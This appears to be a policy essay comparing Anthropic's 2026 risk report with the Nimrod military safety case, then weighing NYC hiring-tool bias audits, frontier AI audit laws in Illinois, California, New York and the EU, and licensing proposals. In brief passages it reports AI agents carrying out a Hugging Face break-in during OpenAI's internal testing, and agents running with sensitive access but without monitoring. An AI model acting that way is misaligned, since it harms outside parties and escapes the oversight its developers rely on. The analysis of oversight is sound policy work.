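| Fault in military safety cases | Anthropic's August 2026 report |
|---|---|
| The authors assume the system is safe | Partly shared. Most of the main claims say that some harm is unlikely or that a risk is low, but a section on limitations lists ways they could be wrong. |
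| They write it only to comply, in a standard format | Partly shared. Company policy calls for these reports, though Anthropic wrote the 2025 pilot before it had to. |
| They describe old equipment as designed and ignore wear | The problem is speed instead of age. The report came out on August 14 and covered the period to July 15. |
| Consultants write it | Not shared. Anthropic wrote its own report. |
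| The people who use the system have no part in it | Probably not shared, because Anthropic's staff use the models they build. |
| It is too long | Shared. It has 186 pages. |
| The language is obscure | Shared in places. One claim concerns "unknown severe context-dependent misalignment". |
| It costs more than the risk warrants | Unclear. The cost is not public, but the possible harm is enormous. |
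| Trivial hazards get as much attention as catastrophic ones | Not shared. The report concentrates on catastrophic risks. |
| Auditors check the process but not the argument | Not shared. METR's main objections were to the argument. |
| It sits on a shelf | Less of a problem. Anyone can read the public version, and METR and several commentators did. |

The report does better than the Nimrod's safety case on most of these points. It is still long and uses awkward terms, but METR was able to read it. The more serious remaining similarity is the assumption that the system is safe, which did far more damage in the Nimrod's case than length or wording did.

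Anthropic claims that experience with its earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. This argument has a similar weakness to the one from the Nimrod's 30 years of flying, because each new AI model differs from earlier ones. Anthropic acknowledges in its list of limitations that dangerous capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. Hawkins would call this an undercutting challenge, and Anthropic deserves credit for including it in the same document. METR's verdict suggests that the company had not fully answered it.

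The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the misalignment assessment. Claude may well catch errors that tired people miss. But the assessment is about whether models like Claude are trustworthy, so Claude's approval provides little independent support.

Anthropic was more candid than BAE Systems, which concealed how many of the Nimrod's hazards it had left open. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi, highlights several embarrassing disclosures, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic also disclosed that its classifiers, programs that are supposed to block help with biological weapons, did not run on its contractors' chats for eleven months, a total of 133 million chats. The Next Web considers this the most serious disclosure in Anthropic's report.

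Anthropic reported this gap about four months after it ended. METR's two reviews of the August report covered misalignment and automated research, but the gap was in the section on chemical and biological weapons. A reader who knew only that METR had reviewed the report might easily assume that someone outside the company had also checked that section.

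## Will legally required audits of AI developers be more than paperwork?

METR can review a developer only with the developer's permission. In July 2026 Illinois passed a law requiring yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers, but the requirement starts in 2028, so nobody knows yet what these audits will be like. Compulsory audits already exist in New York City, where, since July 2023, employers have had to commission yearly audits of the software they use to choose between job applicants.

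### Bias audits in New York City

Hiring software can discriminate unintentionally. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) mentions a tool that marked applicants down for having the word "women's" on their résumés, as in "women's chess club". Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by race and sex. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

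The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from each group. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose tool scored 0.3 would satisfy this law by publishing the figure, though it might then be sued under another law.

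Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit, because the other's recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several. An outsider would find it very hard to check how much weight recruiters give the score.

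Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. The researchers did not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law. Some may have had no tool to audit, while others may have decided that their tool fell outside the law, or paid for an audit and not published it. *Null Compliance* calls this "null compliance" because someone who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one.

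Employers with bad audit results have a good reason not to publish them. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case built on published figures could cost much more. In the audits they found, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. This may be because the tools were fair, or because employers with unfair tools didn't publish their audits.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected all the audits they could find from the law's first 16 months, 116 in total. Some audits used a random-number function to make up applicants' scores, so their results could not depend on whether the real tool was biased. Invented data was fairly rare, though, and three quarters of the audit reports used data from real applicants.

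In 83% of the real audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the tool in the earlier example had also assessed 50 people who did not state their sex, and all of them were women. If the tool rejected them all, it would have selected 40 of 150 women, and their impact ratio would be 0.53. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published ratios and found that, in the worst case, 70% could have been below 0.8. The missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, however, and under a milder assumption the share was 28%.

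Fifty-three percent of the audits included at least one unfavorable ratio, below 0.8. But one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" does not seem to have published any failures.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly in response to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State comptroller published a review of this enforcement, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises. Of the test calls the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Back-checks of pollution auditors in Gujarat revealed a similar gap.

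The department fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, citing limited resources, and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance, because most of the test complaints never reached the department. The hotline told one test caller to complain to the employer. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells these audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper, which advises employers, describes the same main failures.

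Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law "has not effectively established an auditing regime". It created some business for auditors and some public information, but no reliable way to find out which employers were using biased tools.

### Four frontier AI laws

The laws on frontier AI apply to far fewer companies, and those companies cannot so easily decide that they are exempt. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York State's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the most capable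 models, whose failures could cause large-scale damage.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)). The RAISE Act that New York's governor signed in December 2025 would have required one every year (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). It would also have banned developers from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Amendments signed in March 2026 removed both provisions and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026)). California's own expert group had recommended third-party audits (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*), but SB 53 does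 not require them.

In the EU, most of the relevant developers have signed a code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. The code requires independent external evaluation, which its drafters had discussed dropping (Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025)). Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has also had its own powers, described in Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026).

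| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must outsiders check? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No | Yes for companies that sign the code, with exemptions. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself. |
| Who chooses the checker? | The developer, which also pays | The developer, if it uses one | The developer, if it uses one | The developer under the code, or the AI Office for its own evaluations |
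| What may the checker see? | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | Whatever the developer allows | Whatever the developer allows | The AI Office can demand documents, access to the model and source code. |
| Does the checker judge safety or only compliance? | Mainly compliance with the law and the developer's own framework | Neither is required | Neither is required | The AI Office can judge both. |
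| Who learns the result? | The developer, then the state and the public, with redactions | The developer must publish how far outsiders were involved. | Same as California | The AI Office, for its own evaluations |
| What can follow a violation? | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later one | A fine of up to $1 million each time | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, or an order to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

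In California and New York, the rules on outside scrutiny therefore mostly require disclosure. Under SB 53, a large developer's report on a new model must state "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" (DLA Piper (2025)), so a developer that used none could comply by saying so. New York's law, however, gives a new state office broad power to write rules, including further reporting requirements, so its requirements may become stricter without another vote.

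### How much could an Illinois auditor do?

In Illinois, a developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. These rules address the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the following year. That was much of the problem in Gujarat before researchers changed how plants got their auditors. Illinois does not assign auditors randomly, limit how long they can keep a client, or have their work independently repeated.

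The right of access is the law's best feature. METR has had to negotiate what it could see, but an Illinois auditor will be entitled to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, and to other material the audit needs. The developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and make the auditor work on its premises. These are reasonable precautions against theft, but they will make it harder for others to check the auditor's conclusions later. The Act mentions only "materials", so a developer might argue that it does not have to let the auditor interview staff or run tests on a model.

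The test the auditor applies is less satisfactory. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with a section of the Act that requires it to publish a safety framework and follow it. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes this as checking that companies comply with "their own standards". A developer that broke a promise to pause in dangerous circumstances would fail, while a competitor that had promised only to consider appropriate measures would pass, even if its model was more dangerous.

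The developer can also change its standards, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a framework for legal purposes that is weaker than their voluntary one, and they will presumably want the auditor to examine the weaker document.

The Act may still let an ambitious auditor go further. The section that the auditor checks also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. To judge compliance, an auditor would have to consider whether it was reasonable to call the risk low, which is much the same question that METR's reviews have dealt with. A less ambitious auditor could note that nobody had found evidence of bad faith and stop there. I expect the developers' lawyers to favour the narrower reading.

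The developer receives the audit report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but the Act allows redactions there too. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public-records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected the state to obtain one somehow. If it never does, nobody in government will be able to tell whether the developer removed trade secrets or the worst findings.

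A bad audit report carries no penalty by itself. The Illinois law provides for fines if a developer skips the audit or breaks its own framework, but only the attorney general can sue for them. A $1 million fine is less than a day's revenue for a company with $500 million a year, the smallest the law covers. The fine, F in the earlier model of inspections, is therefore tiny compared with what a company could gain by releasing a valuable AI model early. Fines for several violations could add up, though, and bad publicity or a lawsuit might cost more than the fine.

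Some failures in 2026 suggest what such an audit could achieve. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for eleven months on its contractors' chats. A yearly audit would probably have fallen within that period, and if Anthropic's framework promised those filters, an auditor who sampled the records could have found the gap. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor would have had to decide what OpenAI's framework meant, which no independent body did at the time. But that decision might have come months after the release, and the auditor could not have stopped the release.

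### Europe's unused leverage

The AI Office could do much more than an Illinois auditor, but it plans to keep most of its powers in reserve. The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its first tool of choice, and said that in one important way "nothing changes in August". It may use its formal powers if these talks are not enough.

Starting with persuasion is sensible if developers believe the office will go further when persuasion fails, as Ayres and Braithwaite argued. Christoph points to an encouraging precedent. The Commission opened formal proceedings against the social network X within months of gaining similar powers over large online platforms, and companies that might have treated the rules as a formality took notice. But the team that handled that case was larger and had years of experience in competition cases, while the unit that oversees the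 riskiest AI models is small. Christoph cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a developer can skip the code's required external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The first exemption prevents repeated work on near-identical models. It could also let a developer avoid scrutiny of a model that resembles an older one on benchmarks but behaves differently when it works alone for hours.

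### Are weak audits better than none?

Critics of weak audits worry about "audit washing", in which a company uses a superficial audit to look responsible. Gerchick and colleagues quote a hiring software vendor that said its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The published version of the audit did not even give the number of applicants in each group, so a job applicant who believed the vendor would have been better off not knowing about it.

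The same thing could easily happen with frontier AI. An Illinois auditor might find only that a developer followed an undemanding framework, yet the developer could announce that it had passed an independent safety audit. Judges might then accept the audit as proof of reasonable care, as Edelman found they did with anti-discrimination procedures. Requiring auditors to state prominently what they did not examine would help a little, but most people would read only the developer's announcement.

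Defenders of modest laws reply that these laws are a first step toward strong oversight. They argue that requiring developers to publish frameworks gives auditors something definite to check, and that more people will train as auditors once audits are compulsory. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a step from transparency to verification. Illinois adopted many of California's definitions and added an audit requirement less than a year after California passed SB 53. By January 2029, a year after the audits begin, the state agency must recommend any changes to the Act.

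This is some evidence for the defenders, but a modest law can also weaken over time. New York State dropped its audit requirement before anybody had conducted an audit. New York City's law requires a new audit every year. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023, but could find a new report the next year for only 13 of them. The outcome seems to depend on whether somebody with staff and money follows up.

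Opponents of heavy requirements complain instead that they produce paperwork and favour large firms. Suppose an audit costs $2 million, including the time of the developer's staff. That is 0.4% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, but 20% for a start-up that brings in $10 million. The start-up falls below the Illinois threshold, so the objection has little force against this law. It would have more force if legislators lowered the threshold or large customers began demanding audits from every developer.

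OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reported, and it passed the state's House 110 to 0 (LegiScan's *IL SB0315*). The companies' support could mean that they sincerely want audits, want their competitors to face them, or expect them to be undemanding.

The complaint that audits are paperwork is harder to answer, because a developer that can be fined for breaking its own framework has an incentive to promise less. Raising the fines without setting minimum standards would strengthen that incentive. Legislators who want audits to improve safety therefore need to specify some of what developers must promise, even though they may get the details wrong.

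### Audit boards and permission to release

One proposal is to oversee the auditors themselves. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act set up a board that registers listed companies' auditors, sets standards for them and re-examines samples of their work. In 2022, Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed an oversight board for AI auditors. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly audits of frontier developers under binding state rules.

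An AI audit board could also assign auditors to developers, pay them from a common fund and send a second team to repeat part of each audit, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. From January 2027, Illinois will charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of administering its Act, which could be the start of such a fund. Random assignment would help less than it did in Gujarat, because there may be only a handful of developers and auditors, who will soon know one another well.

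A board would need standards to enforce. The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI safety auditing has no generally accepted standards yet. The first few auditors will have to decide for themselves how many records to sample or when to repeat a developer's tests. Written standards would make it harder for a developer to shop for a lenient auditor. But they could also become a checklist that misses whatever is new about next year's models, as the industry code at Bedford did not cover how crews ran their checklists.

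A more drastic proposal is to audit models before release, with the power to block the release. In 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced models to get a licence from an independent body. Auditing before release would fix the weakness shared by METR's reviews and the Illinois audits, whose findings may arrive when the model is already in use.

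An agency with the power to block releases would also block some safe models. Suppose 5 in every 100 new models are too dangerous to release, and an audit blocks 80% of those and 10% of the safe ones. It would stop four dangerous models and nine or ten safe ones. Delaying ten safe models by a month is well worth it if the four would have caused catastrophes, but probably not if they would have caused minor harm. The agency could also come under so much pressure from developers that it approved everything, as the ethics board Coast apparently did with the same kind of power.

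Timing is also a problem. If a developer releases a major model about every 110 days, a month-long audit takes up more than a quarter of that time. A check before release would also not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was still testing the agents internally when they carried it out. The check would have to come earlier, before a developer runs a new model with access to the developer's own systems.

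All of these proposals need auditors who understand frontier models. METR used the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks to study how fast one company was improving its models. At that rate, studying a dozen developers once a year would take about 330 person-weeks, or seven full-time people. A full audit covers many more questions and might take five times as long, but that is still only about 35 people. The difficulty is finding 35 who have the skills, would accept an auditor's pay and own no shares in the companies they examine.

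The shortage will affect the EU and Illinois differently. Under the EU's code, a developer that cannot appoint a qualified evaluator is exempt from external evaluation, so the shortage directly weakens the requirement. Illinois has no such exemption and requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", but it has no body to license them, so the developer will be the first to judge whether its auditor is competent.
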